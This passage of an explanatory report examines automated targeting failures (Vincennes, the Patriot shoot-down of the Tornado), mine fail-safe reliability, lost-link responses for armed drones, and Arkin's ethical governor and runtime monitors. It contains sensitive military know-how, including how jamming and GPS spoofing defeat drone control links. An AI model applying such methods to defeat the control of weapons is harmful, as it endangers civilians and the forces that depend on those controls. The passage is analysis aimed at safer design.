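There is no good evidence that the reused track number caused the shoot-down, and the reuse does little to explain the reports of a descent. Five seconds is a short time to notice a descent, and the coordinator does not appear in the timeline among those who selected the wrong aircraft. He also remembered the number changing to 4131 while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. The theory cannot be ruled out entirely, because another operator testified that he had announced a falling altitude on an internal circuit without giving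 a track number.

### What the tapes could not settle

The worst gaps in the data concern the people who made the decision. Analysts could not extract data from the part of Aegis that ran the command displays, so they could not determine what Rogers, his air-warfare adviser or the tactical action officer did at their consoles. The ship taped some radio nets, but the inquiry's list of them does not include the internal circuits on which the crew discussed the F-14 and its supposed descent. Accounts of who said what, and when, therefore rely mostly on memory.

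Some of the best evidence about judgement came from testimony. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his adviser for the air picture. The large screen in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. The adviser could have read the altitude on his own console but did not check it. A recorder might have shown this, but it could not have explained why. The adviser told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these people before and had no reason to doubt them.

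The reviewers also disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have settled the issue, because so much else was still uncertain and an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. A better log would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what Rogers would have done with different information.

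The captain of the Sides had the same aircraft on his screens, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat. His reasons included its path relative to his ship, the absence of fighter radar signals and what he knew about the F-14's ability to attack ships. His situation was easier than the Vincennes captain's, because the airliner was not heading straight for him and he was not fighting gunboats.

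### How Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile

In 2003 the Patriot batteries' main job was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 March an RAF Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at almost 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the board of inquiry's findings.

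Patriot's software identifies hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including a failure to answer an identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it started to descend. The software failed the tracking condition from the previous section because it would report a missile not only when there was one, but also when a friendly jet with a silent transponder descended at an angle that fit the criteria.

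The transponder was silent because the identification system had failed in a way that the people involved could not easily notice. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's equipment for querying Mode 4 was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's Mode 4 passed a ground crew test before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. If so, loading the Mode 1 codes might not have helped, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

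The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried it, got no reply, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had drilled them in recognizing generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed very dangerous because they believed a missile was about to hit their radar.

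The crew also had little information to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that the machine was making the decisions. The board thought a crew with more information about the airspace would have been more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

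### Missing data and a misleading error rate

The British board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. It also exchanged information with a parallel US Army investigation. The board's published summary does not mention a recording of what the Patriot crew saw on their screens.

There is even less public information about the F/A-18. Its pilot, Nathan White, was killed while returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed both losses and a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The panel's full report is secret, but according to its public summary, Patriot classified one of the two lost aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other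 as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The panel reported that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

The summary does contain numbers that help to explain why trusting the software was a poor policy. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two mistaken attacks in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000, which sounds excellent. But of the eleven engagements in the summary (nine missiles and two friendly aircraft), nearly one in five was a mistake:

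2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

This is the more relevant figure for a crew deciding whether to fire, because it measures how often the targets that crews attacked were really enemies. It is only a rough guide, because the crew that hit the Tornado had no such figure in the first days of the war, and the data exclude false alarms that crews did not fire on. Still, the panel concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by 4,000 to one.

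### What a record can establish about judgement

Neither trusting the machine nor letting the humans decide would have been a good general rule in these two cases. The 290 people killed by the Vincennes might have lived if its crew had relied on their computer's data, whereas the two men in the Tornado might have lived if the Patriot crew had questioned theirs.

The Vincennes tapes revealed a human error because they conflicted with what the crew believed. A complete recording of the Patriot crew's screen would presumably have shown a missile symbol and no reply to the identification query, as the inquiry described, and so would have supported the crew's account. An investigator might still attribute their decision to automation bias. But the crew did run the check available to them, the identification query, and the lack of a reply was consistent with the software's classification.

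A useful trace would have to find decisions that other people had made earlier. Somebody approved criteria broad enough to fit a descending jet. Somebody sent the battery into the war before its communications equipment arrived, and others planned the Tornado's route home without taking account of the Patriot missiles' range. The published summary of the British inquiry does not name any of these people or date their decisions. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly.

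Tracing is much easier for the Vincennes, up to a point. Rogers gave the order and turned the key, and he knew he was responsible for the ship's weapons. It is less clear how well he understood the air picture. By his own account, he left reading the consoles to his operators because they were better trained for it. The person with the authority to fire therefore depended on several people to pass on a number he could have looked up himself.

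### Who was held responsible

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by any American. General Crist had administratively censured one person, whose name is blacked out in the public version of the US Department of Defense report. A memo in another copy of the report shows that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the censure withdrawn. No sailor or officer faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it.

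The inquiry was not independent. Fogarty was Crist's director of policy and plans, and he had to judge whether another of Crist's subordinates, the task force commander, had been right to let Rogers fire. He concluded that the decision was correct. Nevertheless, his report includes facts that were embarrassing for the Navy, such as the ship's entry into Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle. Its most important findings also rest on data that other experts could check, so they deserve more weight than its opinions about blame.

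After the Tornado was lost, US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the loss had no single cause. The crew may well have deserved this leniency, but the finding that they followed the rules suggests that responsibility lies with whoever wrote them, and the published findings do not hold those people responsible. The case differs from the "moral crumple zone" of the previous section, in which the nearest operator absorbs the blame, because the operators were cleared and nobody else was publicly blamed.

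### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large Aegis screens and making the transponder device follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected. He also wanted crews to practise with simulated airliners close to hostile targets. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement. Crist said he would correct the existing instruction to treat every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. When Carlucci released the report, he said the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

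For Patriot, the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. These supporting changes matter because the crew that hit the Tornado already had to decide whether to fire, and an extra approval button would have given them no new information. The panel also wanted to repair Mode 4, improve data sharing between air-defence systems, and provide safe corridors for returning aircraft.

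The head of RAF Strike Command added a requirement for every aircraft to exchange an identification query and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's identification system could fail. The Ministry of Defence said work on these changes was under way by May 2004. The coalition already had a safe procedure for aircraft whose identification system had failed, but the Tornado's crew could not use it because they did not know theirs had failed.

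## Fail-safe mechanisms: mines that switch themselves off and drones that lose contact

The Tornado's crew had a safe procedure for a failed identification system, but they could use it only if they noticed the failure. Some landmines have a fail-safe that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure, because their fuzes are battery-powered and stop working when the battery runs out. Mines are also among the few weapons for which a treaty sets a maximum failure rate for a fail-safe.

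### One mine in a thousand

Like the imagined loitering munition, a landmine kills at a time and place that nobody picked exactly, though it does not identify anything. The convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons already regulates mines through Amended Protocol II, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996). It distinguishes self-destruction, in which a built-in mechanism destroys the mine, from self-deactivation, in which the mine becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

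Antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance must have both. The technical annex sets two limits:

- no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days;
- no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days, counting both mechanisms together.

Antipersonnel mines laid by hand must meet the same limits, unless they lie in a marked and guarded area that keeps civilians out. The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is much weaker. It requires comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the annex gives no figures for these mines.

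Suppose an aircraft drops 1,000 antipersonnel mines and all of them activate. Up to 100 may survive the first mechanism, and at most one may still work after 120 days. If the first mechanism does no better than the limit, the backup may therefore fail in at most 1% of the survivors:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The backup's 1% failure rate has to hold among the mines that failed to self-destruct, which may differ from ordinary mines. Suppose a manufacturer tests each mechanism separately on 1,000 mines and finds that self-destruction fails in 100 and the backup fails in 10. If the failures are independent, about one mine will have both. But the test results would be the same if a single wiring fault caused all ten backup failures and also stopped the self-destruct mechanism, and that would leave ten working mines, ten times the limit. Even if only two of the ten backup failures came from a shared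 fault, the expected number of working mines would be nearly three.

The battery is a good backup partly because a flat battery disables the fuze as well as preventing the mine from blowing itself up. The dangerous faults are those that stop the timer while the fuze still works and the battery is still charged.

These limits matter less to states that have renounced antipersonnel mines under the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but that group has shrunk. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty, and Poland is moving to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The United States never joined. In 2020 the Department of Defense defended wider use of antipersonnel mines by arguing that they would self-destruct or, if that failed, self-deactivate. Human Rights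 Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020.

### The proving ground and Kuwait

How well do these mechanisms work? In a 2002 report on the 1991 Gulf War, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, collected figures that are very hard to reconcile:

| Who produced the figure | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon office in charge of mines | Almost 67,000 mines tested at a proving ground over 14 years | No live mines left; 0.01% fail to self-destruct |
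| US Army field manual, 1998 | Guidance to troops | 2 to 5% fail to self-destruct |
| US Army study, 2000 | Dud rates for one artillery-fired antitank mine | Over 7% with short fuze settings, over 10% with long ones |
| Conventional Munitions Systems, a clearance contractor | One of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield | 1,977 mine duds |

When none of *n* independent trials fails, a standard rule of thumb puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For the 67,000 mines tested on the proving ground, that limit is about one in 22,000, far better than the Protocol requires. However, the estimate applies only to mines on that proving ground.

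American forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the war. At the Pentagon's failure rate of 0.01%, about 12 would have been duds, but the contractor reported 1,977 from its sector alone. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobby group in Washington, says the failure rate was 150 times higher than the Pentagon's figure. That comparison assumes the contractor's count is accurate.

The Department of Defense objected that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. Its strongest example was that the contractor reported 746 duds of RAAM, an artillery-fired antitank mine, although American forces had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve the discrepancy. It noted that the department offered no alternative data, and that the department's own mine programme manager had visited the clearance work and thought the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

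Even if the Pentagon is right about RAAM and all artillery-fired mines are excluded, the contractor's count still includes 1,046 duds from Gator, a system that scatters antitank and antipersonnel mines from aircraft. Aircraft dropped 116,770 Gator mines, so the official dud rate of 0.01% would mean about 12 duds, and the contractor counted some 90 times that. Unrecorded use can't explain the gap, because American forces would have had to drop over ten million Gator mines to produce 1,046 duds at the official rate, and they had brought 2.2 million mines of all kinds to the region. Unless the contractor also misidentified nearly all of the Gator duds, the 0.01% figure cannot be right for Kuwait.

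The same evidence does not show that the mines would have broken the Protocol's limits, which states adopted five years after the war. The contractor found 841 antipersonnel Gator duds, about 3% of all the antipersonnel Gators dropped in the war. Duds in other sectors and in Iraq would raise that share by an unknown amount, but the limit is 10%. A dud also may not be able to explode. In a test of another scatterable system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed, but 24 of those had never armed and only one could explode.

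Clearance workers in Kuwait nevertheless believed they had seen Gator duds explode for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, and guessed that the desert heat had set them off. By then the batteries should have been flat for months. A mine that no longer functions as a mine still contains its explosive, and the one-in-1,000 limit does not cover that danger. Military disposal teams also plan for late explosions, waiting 22 days before they approach Gator duds. That is the longest timer setting, 15 days, plus a margin of about half.

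On the battlefield, many mines can also fail for the same reason, which testing each mine separately can miss. Mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces, and all the mines in a field lie on the same ground. According to the Pentagon, every American mine since 1970 has used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation, so a weakness in one type may exist in all of them.

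Age may be another shared cause. When the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch pointed out that the batteries in these decades-old weapons deteriorate, as reported in TRT World's *Aid groups express horror as US decides to send landmines to Ukraine*. Her concern is reasonable, although a weak battery makes self-destruction less reliable but also brings self-deactivation forward. The likely result is more unexploded mines that no longer explode when stepped on but still need clearing.

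Self-destruction can be dangerous even when it works. In March 2026, Iranian state media showed images of what three experts consulted by the investigative group Bellingcat believed were Gator antitank mines, which self-destruct by exploding when a timer runs out. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. The campaigners' *Landmine Monitor* reported that the mines were likely in or near populated areas. If so, the timed explosions could have endangered residents, as could the mines' fuzes before then.

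People can keep away only if they know where the mines are and when the timers started. The Protocol therefore requires a record of the area, the number and type of mines, the time of laying and the self-destruct period. In the Gulf War, according to an Army report quoted by GAO, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. American ground units later found themselves manoeuvring through the minefields, with no way of finding out what timer settings their own side had chosen.

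### Stopping a munition in flight

Loitering munitions are harder to make fail-safe than stationary mines because a drone that stops working in flight falls on whatever is below it. Their designers have three main tools: an abort command, limits on time and area, and a programmed response to a lost link.

An abort command is only useful if it arrives while the munition can still pull up. Suppose the imagined munition has a working video link and starts its dive at the harvester ten seconds before impact. The operator takes five seconds to realize that the target is a harvester, not a gun, the command takes one second to arrive, and the munition needs three seconds to pull up, which leaves one second to spare. A designer could gain far more time by making the munition show the operator its chosen target for half a minute before diving than by speeding up the link.

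Time limits work without a communications link. The munition hit the harvester sixty-four minutes after launch, so a one-hour limit would have saved the driver. This would have been luck, since the commander did not know when harvesting would start, but shorter limits leave less time for her assumptions to become false.

Area limits depend on the munition knowing its position, and an enemy who jams radio links will often jam satellite navigation too. The munition can then estimate its position from its own measured movements, with an error that grows over time. If that error may be as large as *e* kilometres, the munition should stay at least *e* kilometres inside every edge of its six-by-four-kilometre rectangle. The area in which it may attack shrinks to:

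(6 − 2*e*) × (4 − 2*e*)

With a position error of half a kilometre, the munition may attack in only 15 of the original 24 square kilometres. With an error of one kilometre, 8 remain, and with an error of two kilometres, it may not attack anywhere. This is a better fail-safe than a single "position lost" alarm because the permitted area shrinks gradually as the position information gets worse.

### What to do when the link goes silent

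The idea that a weapon should become harmless when people lose control of it is more than a century old. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. This works for a mine adrift at sea. An armed drone over land has several options, and each can go badly wrong:

| Response to a lost link | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
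|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The route home is clear and the landing site is away from people | The drone brings explosives back, may reveal the launch site, and may look hostile to friendly air defences |
| Loiter | The interruption is likely to be short | Fuel runs out while the drone is still over the jammed area |
| Crash | There is water or empty land below | The crash kills people, or the enemy recovers the wreck |
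| Disarm, then come down | A falling drone is less dangerous than an explosion | The unexploded charge endangers whoever finds it |
| Continue the attack | A person has already chosen a fixed target | Civilians may have arrived since then |

A drone returning with a dead radio could meet the Tornado's fate, because it would not answer identification queries either.

A lift can stop and a railway signal can turn red when something fails, because stopping is nearly always safer. An armed drone that loses contact has no equivalent safe response. Each option endangers different people: the army's own troops, the people below, whoever finds the wreck, or the people at the target. The least harmful option depends on where the drone is and why it lost contact, and jamming can prevent it from determining either.

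Planners can do better by choosing a response to lost contact for each part of the route. The munition might return if it loses contact over friendly territory, ditch if it is near a lake, and disarm if it is over farmland. People would make these decisions before launch, and an inquiry could examine them if the planners recorded them.

"Continue" can also mean either that a munition finishes its attack on a target an officer has selected, such as a bridge, or that it keeps searching and chooses a new one. The Pentagon's lost-communication rule for semi-autonomous weapons depends on this difference. In the first case, the officer did make a judgement about that target, though it may be out of date.

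### The jamming problem

A human needs a communications link to a munition to stop it. Enemies jam these links, and jamming is one of the main reasons for building munitions that can attack without a link. Armies will therefore tend to use autonomy where an abort command is least likely to get through.

Overall figures for link reliability can hide how often autonomous weapons lose contact. An army that flies 90 remotely piloted drones in quiet sectors and 10 autonomous drones in heavily jammed ones could truthfully report that its drones kept their links on 90% of flights, even if all 10 autonomous drones lost contact.

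Jamming can also move a supervised weapon from the fourth of Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control to the fifth, where no human is involved, without any change to its design or settings. Assessors should treat such a weapon as unsupervised from the start, unless it stops attacking when supervision ends.

One way to achieve that is to keep the munition armed only while it receives a permission signal, renewed every few seconds. Jamming would then disarm the munition instead of blocking an order to stop. In the harvester case, the munition would have disarmed soon after it reached the jammed area, and the driver would have lived. The army's attack would also have failed even if the target had been military.

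The main objection to fail-safes that disarm a weapon when it loses contact is that an enemy can trigger them with a jammer, which is much cheaper than a missile. A predictable response may also help the enemy capture the weapon. After Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that his side had cut its link and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the claim remains unproven, but the method he described would exploit a rule that sends a drone back to base when it loses contact. Commanders who fear such methods have a good reason to set a weapon to continue its mission instead.

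Engineers have several replies, which solve different parts of the problem:

- Cryptographic signatures stop an enemy from forging an abort or permission signal. They do nothing against jamming, because there is no message to check.
- Directional antennas, relay aircraft and fibre-optic cables make the link harder to cut. Drones in Ukraine already trail such cables, which radio jamming cannot affect, but cables limit range and can snag or break.
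- A graded response gives the enemy less. The munition could hold its fire after a few seconds of silence, fly out of the jammed area to regain contact, and disarm only when its fuel is nearly gone.
- Clocks, fuel gauges and motion sensors inside the munition can trigger a shutdown without any signal from outside, as the mine's battery does. A radio jammer cannot trigger them early or hold them off.

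The graded response is probably the most useful of these because a weapon that would otherwise be lost is only delayed. The attack still will not happen if jamming covers the whole target area until the fuel runs out.

The commander still has to choose how many mistaken attacks to accept. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, the enemy jams 70 of them throughout, and the software picks a wrong target in 5% of its attacks. If the jammed munitions continue, they will on average attack 66.5 military targets and 3.5 civilian or other wrong ones, with nobody able to intervene. If they disarm, they will attack nothing. Continuing might be defensible on the open sea, where the error rate might be close to zero. Over farmland in August the rate could be far above 5%, and the commander would need to know it before choosing the setting. In the harvester case nobody had measured it, because the testers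 had worked in a desert.

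## Software that can refuse to fire: the ethical governor and runtime monitors

A weapon that disarms when it loses its communication link can still attack the wrong target while the link works. A runtime monitor adds a check just before each attack. This program, separate from the one that chose the target, compares the proposed attack with a set of rules and blocks any attack that breaks one. In fighter jets, a runtime monitor has already saved a dozen aircraft from flying into the ground. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed a well-known version for weapons between 2007 and 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office.

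### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's 2007 report *Governing Lethal Behavior* proposed four additions to an armed robot's software. One suppresses unethical attacks the robot has already planned, and another builds ethical limits into the planning itself. A third uses a rough equivalent of emotions, such as guilt, to make the robot more cautious after a mistake. The fourth tells operators what they are responsible for.

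The first of these is the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that plans the robot's behaviour and the hardware that fires. Each of its rules has a legal source, a plain-language explanation and a logical formula. For example, one prohibition applies when a recognized target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor permanently stores rules from the law of war and loads the rules of engagement separately for each mission.

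Before an attack, the software goes through four questions:

1. Is the robot certain enough that this is a valid target?
2. Does the attack avoid every prohibition?
3. Does at least one obligation apply, such as an order to attack enemy convoys?
4. Is there a weapon and a release point that keep collateral damage acceptable?

A "no" to any of the questions blocks the attack. The third question sets a stricter test than the law, which permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them. Arkin wanted every attack to be based on an instruction that a person had written, partly to make it easier to establish who was responsible.

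To answer the fourth question, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries different release points, discards any that break a prohibition, and keeps the one that causes the least destruction. If the destruction is still too great, it tries a weaker weapon. In the prototype's invented figures, a 500-pound bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could harm civilians within 20 feet.

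The amount of collateral damage the governor allows depends on a military necessity score from 1 to 5. It allows none at 1, low damage at 2, medium at 3 and 4, and high at 5. The hard part of the proportionality judgement is therefore choosing the score, which the software doesn't do.

### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone programmed to attack every enemy it recognized. In the first scenario, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. The group based the scenario on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a Taliban funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

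In the second scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the attack, because the convoy had a necessity score of 2 and the expected civilian harm counted as low.

In both scenarios, the simulator gave the drone the correct identities of the fighters and the convoy, and the locations of the cemetery and the hospital. Arkin's group called accurate target recognition a major assumption of the research. The tests showed that the logic gave the intended answer when its inputs were correct, but they did not measure how often the inputs would be correct in a war.

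The governor would have approved the attack on the harvester because the software had identified the vehicle as a gun with high confidence, no landmark was nearby, and the commander had ordered attacks on self-propelled artillery. The collateral damage estimate would have counted the driver as a member of the gun's crew.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever planned to use the governor. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and "get little or no feedback".

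### Recording who accepted responsibility

The fourth component, the responsibility advisor, was Arkin's answer to the responsibility gap. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a partly finished prototype. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, which the software checks against a server. They then choose a mission that a commander has already approved. The screen shows each obligation to use force, one at a time, followed by relevant news stories and laws. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

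Arkin and colleagues respond to Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. They reply that people can take responsibility deliberately and in advance, if the software makes clear what they are accepting. They extend this to the people who write the rules and those who translate them into code. To address Matthias's worry about machines that learn, they do not let the governor's rules change during a mission, and they require that the operator be told about any changes before the next one.

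This would produce a good record of who authorized what, but much weaker evidence that the person understood the weapon. In the only test the paper reports, an experimenter played an inexperienced operator, so the test showed that the right text appeared on the screen, not that a real operator would absorb it. The advisor also displays rules, but the harvester's driver died because the software sometimes mistook farm machinery for guns. The commander could have read and accepted "attack self-propelled artillery" without learning about that error rate.

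### Overriding the governor

An operator needs nobody's permission to stop an attack that the governor has allowed. Overriding a refusal to fire requires separate authorizations from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must first read an explanation of every rule the attack would break and tick each one off. The system then notifies US military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the override of refusals, so that the governor can err only on the side of not firing.

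The paper combines the two signals with a logical operation called "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true:

permission to fire = governor's permission XOR operator's override

An override therefore reverses whatever the governor has decided, which could be dangerous. Suppose the operator uses the override to stop an attack, and a moment later the target drives up to a hospital, so the governor withdraws its own permission. If the override is still on, the formula now permits firing. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software applies it to every change in the final result and not just to the operator's commands. Separate "stop" and "fire" signals, with "stop" always taking priority, would be safer.

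### How a monitor saves fighter jets

Safety engineers use the same basic arrangement in machines unrelated to weapons. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its three parts. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks whether the action is safe. If it isn't, a simpler backup controller takes over or the monitor modifies the action. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they can leave the primary controller unverified and update it without repeating the verification.

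The monitor has to step in while the backup can still work. Take a car that is 10 metres from a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The highest speed at which it can still stop is:

√(2 × 5 × 10) = 10 metres per second

At 11 metres per second, the car has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it, so a monitor that only checked for contact would react too late to prevent the crash.

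The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works on this principle. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with stored terrain data. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, a US Air Force article by Thuloweit, reports that when the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the ground is no longer a danger. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when the system took over, and the jet levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

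Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The automatic ground collision avoidance system is designed to prevent these crashes. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2026), which reported that Israel would install it too. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same total, counted from late 2014. The company helped to develop the system, so its count isn't independent, but the Air Force Research Laboratory, another developer, gives a similar count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (undated).

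A monitor also depends on its inputs. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16 without the collision avoidance system disappeared over the sea. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reported the air force's statement that a computer failure could have caused the crash. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the lack of the system, because it takes its data from the mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails.

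Auto GCAS has two advantages that a weapon's monitor would lack: the terrain stays where the map shows it, and pulling up is nearly always what the pilot would want. Holding fire is usually the safest choice for civilians, but it can be fatal to a crew under attack. The Patriot crew in 2003 thought a missile was about to hit their radar. If they had been right, blocking the shot might have killed them.

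### Three checks on a loitering munition

Suppose an engineer adds a monitor to the munition from the harvester case. The munition may attack only if it is inside the rectangle, the ninety minutes have not run out, and the classification score is above a threshold. If any check fails, the backup makes it climb and resume its search, or disarm if its time is up. The values in this table are invented:

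| Check | When the munition finds the harvester | Limit | Result | What would make the result wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 1.2 km inside the nearest edge | At least 0.5 km inside | Pass | A position error above 0.7 km |
| Deadline | Impact expected at 3:04 p.m. | 3:30 p.m. | Pass | A slow clock |
| Classification | Score of 0.94 | At least 0.90 | Pass | Something that looks like a gun but isn't |

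The first two checks concern quantities that engineers can measure independently. They can test the clock against a better clock and the navigation against surveyed points, then add a margin for the largest error they expect. They have to apply the checks to the predicted time and place of impact, not the current time and position, for the same reason that the car has to brake early. If a dive takes ten seconds and the munition starts one at 3:29:55, it will hit five seconds after the 3:30 deadline.

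The third check is less precise than it looks, because the score only measures how closely an object resembles the guns in the training pictures. If the classifier mistakes another object for a gun and scores it 0.94, the monitor will confirm that 0.94 is more than 0.90, and the object will pass the check.

Those mistakes can suddenly become more common. Suppose the area contains 10 guns and 100 other vehicles, and the threshold lets through 90% of the guns and 1% of the other vehicles. On average, the monitor would approve attacks on 9 guns and 1 other vehicle, so 10% of its approvals would be wrong. Then the harvest begins and 20 harvesters arrive, half of which score above the threshold:

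(1 + 10) / (9 + 1 + 10) = 55%

More than half of the approvals are now wrong, though the monitor is working as designed. A higher threshold might help, but if it let through 60% of the guns, 20% of the harvesters and nothing else, 4 out of 10 approvals would still be wrong and the munition would attack fewer of the guns. A second classifier would help only to the extent that it made different mistakes, and one trained on the same desert pictures probably wouldn't.

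### Can the law of war become a checklist?

Critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey object that no such set of checks can capture distinction or proportionality. The law largely defines civilians as people who are not members of the armed forces or similar groups, and they lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. A camera can detect a man digging beside a road at night, but whether he is a lawful target depends on whether he is planting a bomb or clearing a ditch. Proportionality is no easier to check, because it requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, which has no natural unit.

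Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". This is true of some rules, such as the one against attacking hospitals, at least where the map is correct. Explicit logic doesn't help with the man at the roadside, because the difficulty there is finding out whether its inputs are true.

His main reply is that robots should be compared with human soldiers, not with perfect judgement. His publisher, Routledge, says his book on the subject shows that the first steps towards robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" are within reach. One of his reasons is that frightened soldiers sometimes kill civilians in what they believe is self-defence. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when the target might be a civilian, even if it is destroyed as a result.

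The comparison is fair, and the Vincennes crew did badly misread accurate data under pressure despite their training. But it is a claim about error rates, and testing it would require figures for soldiers and machines in the same conditions, which Arkin's simulations did not provide. The comparison also omits a third option, a soldier whose weapon has a governor. Arkin and colleagues suggest that when a human directly controls the robot, the software should warn of any violation and require a second trigger pull. A drone pilot at a distant base is also in no physical danger, so removing fear does not require removing the human. The case for full autonomy is stronger where jamming makes remote control impossible, but then a human can't correct the classifier either.

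### Constraints for language models

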